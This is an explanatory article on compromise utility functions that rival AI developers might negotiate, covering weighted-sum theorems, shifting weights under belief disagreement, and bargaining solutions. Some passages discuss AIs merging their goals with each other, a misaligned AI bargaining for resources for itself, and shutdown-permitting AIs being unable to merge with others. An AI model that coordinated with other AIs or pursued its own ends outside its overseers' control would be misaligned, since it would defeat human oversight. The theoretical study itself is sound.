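# Compromise utility functions negotiated among rival builders of powerful AI

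## What a compromise between rival AI builders would be

A compromise utility function is a single goal for an artificial intelligence (AI) that combines the goals of several parties, with a number for each party that sets how much its goals count. The idea applies mainly to groups competing to build very powerful AI. Two companies or two states may want different futures, and each may expect that whoever finishes first can impose its own. They could race to be first, or they could agree beforehand that the AI will pursue a blend of what both want, whichever of them builds it.

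No AI developers have publicly made such a deal, and most writing about it is theoretical. The rivalry is easier to observe. According to the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a few companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. The group's scenario, which builds on this, puts two competitors only one month behind the leader.

### A certain blend against a gamble on everything

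Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two camps racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if that means losing most wild habitat. If each camp values winning at 100 and losing at 0, and the odds are even, each expects 50 from the race. The welfarists then offer to remove only 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They also offer to keep some copies of everything and add robots and painless simulations. The ecologists might find that future about 60 percent as good as winning. If so, the deal gives each camp a certain 60 instead of an expected 50.

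A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and an agent with that function prefers outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, with higher expected numbers. The ecologists' function gives 100 to their own victory, 0 to the welfarists' victory and 60 to the compromise. The welfarists' function gives the same futures 0, 100 and 60. A compromise utility function multiplies each camp's numbers by that camp's weight and adds the results. With weights of one half each, the two victories score 50 and the compromise scores 60, so an AI with this goal chooses the compromise. That choice is Pareto-optimal if no available future would be better for one camp without being worse for the other. The weights don't guarantee each camp a proportional share of what it wants. At 0.7 to 0.3, the ecologists' victory scores 70 and the compromise still scores 60, so the AI would choose the ecologists' victory.

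All this assumes that somebody can load the values, meaning make an AI pursue a chosen goal. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) calls this difficult even for a single person's values, and sets it aside to ask what an AI that serves several parties should do.

In Tomasik's story, the extra 10 points arise because the camps care about partly different things, so each can give up what it values little and the other values a lot. Physical resources can work the same way. If one party needs planets for their iron and another needs stars for their energy, a plan that serves both can put each resource to its best use.

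Risk aversion is a separate reason to compromise, and it holds even when both parties want exactly the same resources. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example with the United States and China. Each controls 10 units of resources today. The winner of the race will control 10,000 and the loser 1. Both value each tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. An even gamble between 10,000 and 1 is therefore worth the same to them as a guaranteed 100, which is midway between the two in powers of ten. An even split would guarantee each of them 5,000. Both powers prefer that split to the race as long as the American chance of winning is between roughly 8 and 92 percent.

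The result depends heavily on the scale assumed in the example. Tomasik points out that two risk-neutral parties who want mutually exclusive things gain nothing from a deal as such. A paperclip maximiser values a two-thirds chance of winning all the resources exactly as much as a guaranteed two-thirds of them. Some parties would even prefer to gamble, such as someone who thinks the value of a happy mind grows with the square of its size. To that person, a 50% chance at all the matter in reach, M, is worth M²/2, while a guaranteed half is worth only M²/4. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, but nobody has shown that the leaders of an AI project are not among them.

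Even parties who are indifferent to risk may dislike the harmful effects of the race itself. Critch worries that nations racing to build AI would each have less time to make sure their systems are safe.

### From merging firms to merging minds

The idea was first applied to AIs rather than their builders. In *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list on 16 July, Dai (2008) started with two ordinary corporations that want to cooperate. They can either trade or merge. Trading involves the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing opportunities because each corporation knows things the other does not. Merging removes some of those costs but raises agency costs, the losses that arise when managers pursue their own ends instead of the owners'.

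Dai argued that two AIs face the same choice, but that merging should suit them much better. They could build a third AI to optimise a weighted average of their two utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. An AI that really has the agreed goal has no other ends to pursue, so nobody needs to keep supervising it. The original two need only check its goal while they build it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If that is right, a society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one remained.

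Dai also considered minds that cannot merge. If they can modify themselves, each could adopt the same combined utility function and remain separate. This would work as well as merging, provided that someone could verify and enforce the change. A trusted third party might do this, but the process could stall when only two groups are left, because there would be no third party to trust. Two leading AI projects, or two superpowers, would start out close to that position.

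In September, within weeks of the proposal, Dai (2008) reported in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* that two rational AIs may find no merger into a rational AI that both would accept, yet agree to merge into one that standard decision theory counts as irrational. This is a problem for the weighted sum itself.

Ten years later Alexander (2018), in *The Hour I First Believed*, described much the same move as a "values handshake". The essay is a half-serious piece of theology for April Fools' Day, and the handshake is one step in its argument. In its example, humans have made an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have made one that wants thumbtacks. If the two fought when they met, either might lose everything, both would divert resources from their goals to weapons, and even the winner might be left weak enough for a third party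 to destroy. The losing AI might also wreck the universe out of spite or strategy. If both can predict who would win, they have little reason to fight at all.

An AI that wants paperclips and a rival that wants thumbtacks could divide the universe in half. Alexander thinks AIs that trusted each other could do better. If both agree that the paperclip AI has a 60 percent chance of winning, each rewrites itself as an agreed successor that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Material can then go to whichever product it suits, without any need to trade, and the AIs are united against any hostile third party. The story is a thought experiment with no model behind it, and it goes from 60-40 odds to a 60-40 mix of products without explaining what weights on the two goals would produce that mix.

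### Three different deals

Human builders could turn this idea into any of three agreements, which differ in how many AIs exist at the end and what each AI is for.

In a joint project, the parties build one AI together, and it serves the blend of their goals from the start. Critch's main example is a pair of nations, "allies or adversaries", deciding whether to cooperate in deploying an extremely powerful system. Another is a couple who buy a domestic robot and then give it conflicting orders. The natural starting point is a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, with the weights to be negotiated, though Critch rejects this form for parties who hold different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) uses the same set-up and lets the parties be individuals, companies or states. If they cannot agree, on Critch's account, each gets its own system and the joint one is never built. Hard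 or complicated bargaining makes that outcome more likely, so an easier way to bargain would itself be valuable. A joint project keeps any one party from ending up alone with the finished machine, but it requires rivals to pool the staff, hardware and secrets that they most want to keep from each other.

Builders can avoid pooling by making a mutual promise. Each continues its own project and undertakes to load the blend if it gets there first. The phrase "whoever wins" describes this form most literally. Similar ideas include Dai's self-modifying minds, each with the same combined function, and Tomasik's suggestion that factions settle on a "compromise payload" before anyone sends out the first probes to colonise space. If every probe carries the same blend, nobody gains by settling more territory than the agreement allows. Oesterheld, writing about cooperation between civilisations in distant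 parts of a multiverse, argues that the collaborators get the full gains from trade only if they all maximise the same weighted sum. That supports a shared goal over separate goals with a few concessions attached. But a mutual promise depends heavily on the winner's conduct after the race is over.

A resource split requires no common goal. In Forethought's version, the United States and China agree on how to divide future resources while neither knows who would otherwise take nearly all of them, and each then uses its share as it likes. They don't have to compare their values on a common scale, and they can limit the deal to certain resources or give it an expiry date. Forethought also sees merit in keeping two systems, since people could compare them and neither could dictate everyone's future. But the parties remain separate powers that must watch each other, and one may need resources,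 such as iron, that fall in the other's share. They can trade for these later, but trading brings back the overhead that Dai hoped a merger would eliminate.

All three differ from the agreements that usually come up in discussions of slowing an AI race. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, for instance, describes a proposed deal between the United States and China with joint control over the supply of new chips, common knowledge of where existing chips are, and data centres that both sides can audit. Those terms restrict hardware, whereas a compromise utility function would settle what the resulting AI is for. Rivals could in principle sign both kinds of agreement.

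### Builders before, AIs after

Dai and Alexander describe AIs bargaining with each other, while Tomasik, Critch and Forethought describe people or governments bargaining before the decisive AI exists. Only some of the reasoning about one case applies to the other, and the two are easy to confuse.

The argument from differing tastes carries over well because it depends only on what the parties want. The argument from the cost of conflict also carries over well. The insurance argument carries over less well because it requires uncertainty about who will win. Forethought finds that the expected surplus from a deal shrinks as time passes and the odds become clearer. In the extreme case, if both AIs in Alexander's story can foresee the winner, weights proportional to each side's chance of victory would be 100 and 0. The loser could then offer only its restraint. Something like this happens in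 one ending of the scenario AI 2027, where the American side gives a weaker Chinese AI some resources in deep space in return for cooperation. Human builders who sign early have more to insure each other against, because the winner is less certain.

*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AIs could coordinate more easily than humans, and on a larger scale, by combining their utility functions. A government or a company cannot do this, because it has no written utility function and cannot rewrite itself to adopt a new one. Dai's two AIs give everything to their successor, whereas two states that built a joint AI would still have their armies and elections, and could change their minds. The saving on agency costs also depends on being able to verify that the new AI has the agreed goal. Builders who could not reliably give an AI the values they intended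 would face an agency problem far worse than any between shareholders and managers.

Courts, contracts and markets help people keep bargains. Tomasik warns that these belong to peaceful societies, and that the "wild west" of AI development offers much less help, especially once one faction has no opposition left.

Builders who leave the compromise for their AIs to negotiate later face two obstacles. First, an AI bargains for the values it actually has. In that ending of AI 2027, the Chinese AI is misaligned, so the resources in deep space go to the AI and not to China. Second, *Strategic implications* points out that an AI that allows humans to shut it down or alter it seemingly cannot merge with one that does not, or with one that allows it on different terms. Builders who keep the ability to shut down their AIs may therefore be preventing the merger they were counting on.

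So the builders would have to work out much of the compromise themselves, and whether they could depends on three questions. The first is how they would set the weight given to each side's values. Tomasik and Alexander both base the weights on each side's chance of winning, which favours stronger builders and requires the rivals to agree on those chances. The second is whether a builder that had powerful AI would keep to the deal when its rival had only a signed agreement. The third is whether signing would reduce the incentive to race. Losing is less bad for a builder whose values are guaranteed some weight, but if stronger builders get more weight, every builder still has a reason to get stronger before the talks begin.

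## What theorems say about blending two sets of values

Bargaining over weights makes sense only if the compromise should be a weighted sum of the two utility functions. An AI could instead maximise their product, serve whichever party is worse off, or serve the parties in turn. The main argument for a sum comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, who was thinking about ethics.

### Harsanyi's theorem

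Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered how somebody should rank outcomes on behalf of a whole society. The theorem assumes that both the individuals' preferences over gambles and the ranking made for society follow expected utility theory. Under this theory, any two gambles can be ranked consistently, and no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it always decides the choice. The theory also requires independence, which means that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two gambles doesn't change which one is preferred.

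The theorem then adds a Pareto condition. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, the society must rank it at least as high, and if someone also finds it better, the society must rank it higher. The society therefore ranks gambles by a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves this using an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each gives a banana utility 1 and a coconut utility 0. Ann's utility for an apple is *a*, and Bob's for a strawberry is *s*. On the joint scale, giving both a banana scores 1 and giving both a coconut scores 0. Let *w* be the joint score when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and *v* the score when they swap. Ann values an apple exactly as much as a lottery that gives her a banana with probability *a* and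 a coconut otherwise. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob therefore scores *aw*. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob scores *sv*.

In one coin flip, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Both flips give Ann an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry. Neither cares which flip they face, so by the Pareto condition the two are equally good. If x is the joint score of the apple and the strawberry together, then x/2 = (aw + sv)/2, so x = aw + sv, where w and v are the weights.

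Rival builders have good reason to want these conditions in a shared AI, because an AI that breaks the Pareto condition will sometimes choose an option that both of them consider worse. For example, an AI might try to protect the worse-off party by scoring every outcome at the lower of the two utilities. Suppose its options are an outcome worth 0.4 to each party and a coin flip between total victory for one (1 and 0) and total victory for the other (0 and 1). Each party expects 0.5 from the flip and would prefer it. But the AI scores both victories at 0, so it chooses the outcome worth 0.4 to each.

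According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, some critics of the premises keep the Pareto condition for certain outcomes but reject it for gambles, and others reject independence. The standard objection, which they take from the philosopher John Broome, is that the theorem may not support utilitarianism because the utility numbers may not measure well-being. Builders negotiating a treaty can mostly ignore that objection, since their deal concerns what they want rather than what is good for them.

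The theorem doesn't determine the weights, since any positive pair satisfies it. Harsanyi's original Pareto condition required only that society be indifferent whenever everyone in it is, which would allow a weight of zero or even a negative one. Even the stronger conditions allow many different choices. Critch notes that serving one player "without regard for player 2" is Pareto-optimal, though no two nations would be likely to agree to it. A weight of 0.6 also has no meaning until the parties have put their utilities on a common scale.

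### When 60-40 means all paperclips

Alexander's two AIs agreed to want paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. A weighted sum with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 will not produce that mix if each AI simply wants as much of its product as possible. If p is the fraction of the universe that becomes paperclips and the rest becomes thumbtacks, the weighted sum is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p. This is highest when p = 1, so the merged AI makes only paperclips, even though the thumbtack AI negotiated a weight of 0.4.

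A weight of 0.51 for paperclips gives the same result. At exactly 0.5, every mix scores the same, so the AI has no reason to choose one over another.

The mix returns if each party has diminishing returns, meaning that it values the first part of the universe more than the last. How much each party gets then depends on how fast its returns diminish:

| Value of a share x to each party | Paperclip share at weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Paperclip share at weights 0.51 and 0.49 |
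|---|---|---|
| x (no diminishing returns) | 100% | 100% |
| square root of x | 69% | 52% |
| logarithm of x | 60% | 51% |

The weights equal the resource shares only when utility is logarithmic in resources, as in Forethought's example, where each tenfold increase in resources adds the same value. A 60-40 blend would give the American and Chinese governments a 60-40 split if both valued resources that way, but a different split if one of them valued resources in direct proportion.

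Critch gives a smaller example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them values no cake at 0, half at 20 and a whole cake at 30, so the second half adds less value than the first. The robot splits the cake equally if the weight on Alice's values is between one third and two thirds, and outside that range it gives the whole cake to one person. Changing Alice's weight from 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore not affect how much cake either of them gets, even if they bargained over it.

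Even without diminishing returns, the merged AI will make both products if some materials suit one better than the other. With weights of 0.6 for paperclips and 0.4 for thumbtacks, it makes thumbtacks wherever matter would yield more than 1.5 times as many thumbtacks as paperclips. This is the gain from merging that Alexander had in mind. But the thumbtack AI's share then depends on which materials the universe contains. To secure a minimum, it could combine the blend with a resource split by asking for a fixed budget, such as 40 percent of all matter, and letting the merged AI decide which 40 percent.

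Another remedy would be to add a term for equality to the AI's goal. The LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues against this. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to give an AI the values that humanity would hold on reflection.) The post treats the axioms as basic and the intuition for equality as untrustworthy, so it concludes that the intuition should probably be dropped where they conflict. That may be good advice for a philosopher designing a goal for everyone, but it is less persuasive between rivals, because a builder who expects to end up with nothing can refuse to sign, however sound the axioms are.

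### A coin flip that no blend prefers

Some conflicting goals can't be reconciled by splitting resources. In the September 2008 message, Dai imagines one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each scores 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each. Two governments that each insist on being the dominant power would be in much the same position.

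Suppose the AIs merge into one that adds their utilities. It will pursue whichever goal has the better chance of success, even if the difference is tiny. The AI with the less promising goal can foresee this and will refuse to merge. Dai argues that that AI should agree only if the merger gives it close to an even chance.

Dai gives no success rates, so suppose the merged AI would succeed with probability 0.9 if it pursued paperclips and 0.8 if it pursued staples. A fair coin flip between the two projects would give the paperclip AI an expected utility of 0.45 and the staple AI 0.40. Both might well prefer that to war.

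No choice of weights will make the merged AI prefer the coin flip to both projects. If the weight on paperclips is w, making paperclips scores 0.9w and making staples scores 0.8(1 − w). The flip scores the average of the two, which can't exceed the larger number. The AI makes paperclips for certain when w is above about 0.47 and staples when w is below that. At the threshold, both projects and the flip score about 0.42, so the AI is indifferent between a fair flip, a loaded one and no flip, and the weights don't determine what it does.

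The reason is easier to see on a graph with one party's expected utility on each axis and everything the AI could achieve marked as a region. Choosing weights is like setting the slope of a ruler and pushing it outwards until it last touches the region. If the region's edge is curved, each slope touches it at one point, and the parties can select any point by adjusting the weights. In Dai's case the edge is a straight line from 0.9 for paperclips to 0.8 for staples, with all the possible coin flips in between, so the ruler touches either one end or the whole line.

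Critch lists this among the unsolved problems of the approach. The weights select a straight stretch of the edge, and parts of that stretch may give someone less than they expect if there is no deal (their disagreement point). If each AI expected 0.3 from fighting, both would accept a lottery that chose paperclips with any probability between a third and five eighths, but if either project were certain, one of them would reject it. Critch suggests altering the utility functions very slightly so that the edge curves, but he does not work out how.

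Dai concluded from this case that rationality needs a broader definition, but the example doesn't require one. The parties could toss the coin before they build anything, then build an ordinary paperclip AI or staple AI. Critch allows for this by assuming that the machine can draw a random number at the start and follow the chosen policy permanently. The case does show that the contract has to specify the lottery as well as the weights. The loser of the toss would also have a strong reason to call for another one.

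### Parties who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the gambles. Dai's other example drops that assumption. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and the next day they can try to open it for $1 per attempt. Each AI values the contents at 3 units of utility and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90 percent confident that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind.

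If the two AIs stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. If they merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, the new AI gives each guess a probability of 0.45. An attempt is worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than 2, so it tries neither. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

Averaging two parties' beliefs causes problems, and Critch's 2017 theorem shows that a Pareto-optimal machine does not do it. In the theorem, each party has its own utility function and its own beliefs about how the world works and what the machine will observe. Together they must choose a policy, a rule that tells the machine what to do after every possible sequence of observations. A policy is Pareto-optimal when it maximises a weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities. Each party calculates its expected utility from its own beliefs, since it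 uses those beliefs to decide whether to sign the agreement.

Suppose now that the machine will observe something, o, before it acts. A's expected utility is a sum over the possible observations, in which each term is the probability A gives to o times what A expects if o occurs. B's has the same form. The total that the machine maximises therefore contains one piece for each observation:

(A's weight × A's probability of o × what A expects after o) + (B's weight × B's probability of o × what B expects after o)

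The machine can choose a different action after each observation, so it maximizes the total by maximizing each piece separately. After seeing o, it in effect multiplies A's weight by the probability A gave to o, and B's weight by the probability B gave to o. It does the same after every further observation. These probabilities take the machine's own actions as given, so neither A nor B gains weight by predicting what the machine will do.

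Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and an event occurs to which A gave a probability of 0.9 and B gave 0.3. Multiplying each party's weight by its probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. Had the event not occurred, the weights would have become 0.125 and 0.875. Before they know the outcome, each party expects its own weight to average about 0.69, which is why both are willing to sign. If just three independent events with these same probabilities all occurred, A would hold 96 percent of the weight.

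If the parties share beliefs, both weights are multiplied by the same number, so their ratio never changes. Harsanyi's fixed weights are therefore a special case.

*Servant of Many Masters*, which Critch wrote with Stuart Russell, applies the rule to the cake. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. A robot that gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green offers each of them an expected 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from cutting it in half. No robot with fixed weights can offer both of them 27, even if it uses the colour to break ties. With shifting weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight from 0.5 to 0.9, which is above the two-thirds at which she gets the whole cake. If Alice had been only 60 percent sure of red and Bob 60 percent sure of green, her weight would have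 risen only to 0.6, and the robot would have cut the cake in half.

The robot is settling a bet, so it is open to the same objections as other bets. Someone who thought red and green equally likely would expect the scheme to give Alice and Bob 15 each, less than the 20 each could have had for certain. Both prefer the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong. The theorem takes those beliefs as given. It shows how to avoid missing a deal that both parties want, but not that the deal is good for them.

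### The safe again

Under Critch's rule, the merged AI judges each original AI's payoff by that AI's own beliefs instead of averaging the two sets of beliefs. Suppose each of Dai's AIs cares only about its own dollar and whatever its own guess brings it. By A's beliefs, spending A's dollar on A's guess is worth 2.7 and keeping it is worth 2. A's weight multiplies both numbers, so the merged AI spends the dollar however small that weight is. It does the same for B. The merged AI therefore tries both combinations, as the separate AIs would have done, and they no longer have that reason to refuse to merge.

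Critch also proves that such a machine behaves like a single, ordinary reasoner that is unsure whether A is right about both its beliefs and its goals, or B is. It treats the weights as the odds. So Dai's merged AI need not be deeply irrational, but it does have to tie a question of fact to a question of value in a way that neither original AI does.

This answer depends on each AI valuing only the money it holds itself, which Dai doesn't spell out. If both AIs valued the two dollars and the contents of the safe no matter who held them, leaving the safe shut would be worth 4 to each, and trying both guesses would be worth at most 3. Acting separately, each would still be tempted to try its own guess. A merged AI with equal weights would leave the safe shut, and both should be glad to have merged.

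Even with separate stakes, the loser under this solution gives up influence over the machine as well as a dollar. When A's combination opens the safe, the machine has observed an event to which A assigned probability 0.9 and B at most 0.1. If their weights started equal, A's weight is now at least 0.9 in every later decision, including those unrelated to safes. If B had assigned A's guess probability zero, B's weight would fall to zero and stay there, because each update multiplies the existing weight.

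The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper*, which announced Critch's result, notes that developers of powerful AI hold a wide range of beliefs about how difficult it is to align an AI with anyone's values. Two builders who disagreed about this could find a shifting blend of their values more attractive than a fixed one, because each would expect events to prove its own view right. The builder proved wrong would then have less say over everything else.

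### Losing a say for having been wrong

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, proved a slightly different form of the theorem and built a small agent that follows it. The agent moves around a grid with two goal squares. One party wants it to reach Goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. The other wants it to reach Goal 2 and believes the grid is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of sending the agent to a neighbouring square it did not choose.

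In the first run, every move worked. The agent set off towards Goal 2, but the party who wanted Goal 1 had believed that moves never fail, so each success multiplied its relative weight by 1.25. After eight successes that weight had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned towards Goal 1. In the second run, the grid was slippery and the first move failed, so the party who wanted Goal 1 lost all its weight and the agent went to Goal 2.

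The researchers also estimated how a losing party would see its prospects at each step, because a party that expects nothing more from the agent may be tempted to stop cooperating. They ran 100 simulations per step using the losing party's own beliefs. The party who wanted Goal 2 kept expecting a good result until the agent turned, and then its expected reward fell sharply. The party who wanted Goal 1 could tell after one slip that the agent would never go there. Neither party could act on these expectations in the experiment, so the runs show when a party would be tempted to leave, but not whether it would do so.

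A referee who reviewed *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* for NeurIPS 2018 doubted that people would accept such an agent, because they often prefer a fair result to a Pareto-optimal one that is unfair in the other side's favour. The objection has some force, though it depends partly on when the parties judge fairness. At signing, the shifting weights treat both parties alike, and both expect to gain. The result looks unfair afterwards to the loser, whose forecast was bad but whose values have not changed.

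A party can sometimes raise its expected weight by misreporting its beliefs. Another referee credited the rule with removing any reason to do so, since accurate beliefs earn weight, but in the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, A could raise its expected final weight from 0.688 to 0.692 by claiming to be certain. The gain is small and A would risk losing all its weight, but a party that cared only about its average weight would still exaggerate. Critch lists honest reporting as an open problem, and expects parties to overstate their alternatives to a deal as well as how much the machine's decisions affect them.

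The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. Rival builders would rarely meet these conditions, because each keeps its best evidence secret. As MIRI points out, the rule gives a large advantage to whoever can better predict what the AI will observe. In a race, that is likely to be the leading builder, which has the most experience with advanced systems. A weaker builder would be foolish to bet against it on equal terms. Critch suggests that the less informed party could give up some weight in exchange for the information, but nobody has worked out how much it should give up.

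*Servant of Many Masters* says that bet-settling contracts could make negotiations more successful if the parties are still willing to uphold them once the bets are settled. The model can't represent a party that changes its mind, because the parties choose a policy and then do nothing more. Real builders could back out, but agreeing on a minimum weight for each party could make that less likely. At signing, each would expect a little less from the bets, but the one who turned out to be wrong would still have a reason to stay in the deal.

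## How bargaining theory would set the weights

Harsanyi's theorem gives the form of a compromise but not the weights. In bargaining theory, the part of game theory that studies how parties divide the gains from cooperating, the usual approach is to select an outcome first and then find weights that would make an AI choose it. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, argues for this order because rules that fix the weights directly can leave a party worse off than with no deal. Treutlein writes about civilisations too far apart to communicate, but the bargaining theory is standard and applies equally well to rivals on one planet.

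### What each side expects from the race

Most bargaining solutions start from the disagreement point, which is what each party expects to get if the talks fail. For rival builders, that usually means racing. Suppose a race has a 30 percent chance of ending in disaster for both, and that otherwise builder A wins with probability 0.6 and builder B with probability 0.4. If total victory is worth 1 to each builder, and defeat and disaster are both worth 0, A expects 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 from racing and B expects 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

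Suppose also that a deal would end the race and remove the danger. If both parties value resources linearly (in direct proportion to the amount), a deal gives them a total of 1 to divide, while the race is worth only 0.70 to them together. A will accept any share above 0.42 and B any share above 0.28, so they have to agree on a share for A between 0.42 and 0.72.

The builders may disagree about their odds of winning. Such disagreement is one possible answer to Tomasik's question of why animals fight at all, when two evenly matched bull seals could split a harem of 100 cows and avoid injury. If A and B each believed they had a 70 percent chance of winning, and the risk of disaster were 30 percent, each would expect 0.49 from the race, and a deal would barely be possible. If the risk were 10 percent, each would expect 0.63, and no split could satisfy both. Each side also has a motive to bluff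 about its strength and to build it up before talks begin.

### The Nash solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point:

(A's utility − 0.42) × (B's utility − 0.28)

If both value resources linearly and A's share is x, the product of their gains over the race is (x − 0.42)(0.72 − x). It peaks halfway between 0.42 and 0.72, so A gets 0.57 and B gets 0.43. Each gains 0.15.

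A's share is a little below its 60 percent chance of winning. If the race carried no risk of disaster, the parties would have nothing to gain from a deal, and the only split both would accept would be 0.60 to 0.40. As the risk that the race kills everyone rises, both disagreement payoffs shrink towards zero and the split moves towards equality, so a strong builder's lead gives it less bargaining power.

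Suppose that B's utility is the square root of its share, so that a quarter of the resources is worth half as much to B as all of them. The disagreement point stays the same, because victory still scores 1 and defeat 0. The product becomes (x − 0.42)(√(1 − x) − 0.28), which peaks when x is about 0.71, leaving B with only about 0.29 of the resources.

The matching weights are those at which an AI maximising the weighted sum would choose the Nash split. Moving a small amount of resources from A to B lowers the sum by A's weight per unit moved and raises it by B's weight divided by twice the square root of B's share. These effects balance at the Nash split when A's weight is about 0.48 and B's is about 0.52. B therefore has more than half of the weight but less than a third of the resources, so a treaty that published only the weights would make B appear to have the larger share.

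At the Nash solution, each party's weight is inversely proportional to its gain. Compared with racing, A gains 0.285 and B gains 0.263, so B has slightly more weight. If both utilities are linear, each party gains 0.15 and the weights are equal. But equal weights don't determine a split in that case, so the treaty would have to specify the 57-43 division itself.

B gets less when its returns diminish because it has less reason to hold out. Suppose the parties are discussing the 57-43 split and either could demand another 5 percent of the resources, at some risk that the talks collapse into a race. A would accept up to a 25 percent risk of collapse. B, whose utility is now the square root of its resources, would accept only about 9 percent, because the offer already gives it most of what it wants and a race would put that at risk.

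Economists have also derived the Nash solution from Ariel Rubinstein's model of haggling. The parties take turns making offers, and each rejection carries some chance that the talks break down. Treutlein notes that as this chance approaches zero, the model's only equilibrium approaches the Nash solution. The solution is therefore a prediction of what patient, well-informed bargainers would agree to, as well as a standard of fairness, though rival AI builders may be neither patient nor well informed.

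Nash's own argument was axiomatic. His is the only solution that meets four conditions:

- The outcome is Pareto-optimal.
- Rescaling a party's utility function changes nothing.
- Swapping the parties' positions swaps their payoffs.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen leaves their choice as it was (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

The condition about rescaling is especially convenient for rivals because they never have to decide whose wishes are more intense. If A measured its utility from 0 to 100, the product would be 100 times larger everywhere but would peak in the same place.

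### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to the fourth condition in 1975. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain:

(A's gain) ÷ (A's largest possible gain) = (B's gain) ÷ (B's largest possible gain)

A party's largest possible gain is what it would gain from the best deal the other would still accept. In the linear example, this is the whole surplus of 0.30 for either party, so each receives half and the split is again 0.57 to 0.43. When B's utility is the square root of its share, A could gain at most 0.50 and B at most 0.48. Each gets about 56 percent of its maximum gain, which leaves B with 0.30 of the resources. Treutlein uses a version that calculates the largest possible gain from each party's best outcome overall, even if the other would reject it. This would give B 0.34.

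The two solutions respond differently when the available options change. In the linear case, suppose that other countries would never tolerate a deal that gave A more than 0.60. The Nash solution still gives A 0.57, because that split is still available. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives A only about 0.53, because the cap reduces A's largest possible gain from 0.30 to 0.18, even though A would not have received more than 0.60 without the cap.

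The Nash solution also has a drawback. It can give a party less when the possibilities expand in that party's favour. Suppose the race is worth 0 to both parties, and the only alternatives are total victory for one of them, a joint plan worth 0.75 to each, or a lottery over these. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both choose the joint plan. Engineers then discover a plan worth 1 to A and 0.7 to B. By mixing it with some chance of total victory for B, the parties could now give B more than before at any positive level of utility for A. But the Nash solution picks the new plan, because 1 × 0.7 is larger than 0.75 × 0.75, and B drops from 0.75 to 0.70. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution raises both parties to 0.77. Its defining axiom, monotonicity, requires that a party not end up with less if the possibilities expand in its favour while the other party's best possible outcome stays the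 same.

Monotonicity seems worth having in a treaty about technology, since new options will keep appearing and no builder should have a reason to hide them. Treutlein still prefers the Nash solution, partly because of a case in which two of three parties want the same thing. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution splits the surplus equally between the two goals, as if the pair were one party, while the Nash solution gives two thirds of it to the shared goal. Treutlein finds the Nash result fairer, but it would also reward a builder for splitting itself into two signatories.

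In larger groups, some members may do better by leaving to make a separate deal. Treutlein shows that the Nash solution does not always prevent this. Cooperation between two parties can even leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated, so a bargain between the two leading builders could harm the one in third place.

### Should strength decide?

Tomasik would set each side's share of a compromise according to its probability of winning if it kept fighting for everything. That probability depends on the side's money, technology and political support, and on how fast these might grow. A small but growing movement should not settle too early, although waiting is risky. Groupon, for example, turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 the stock market valued it at less than that.

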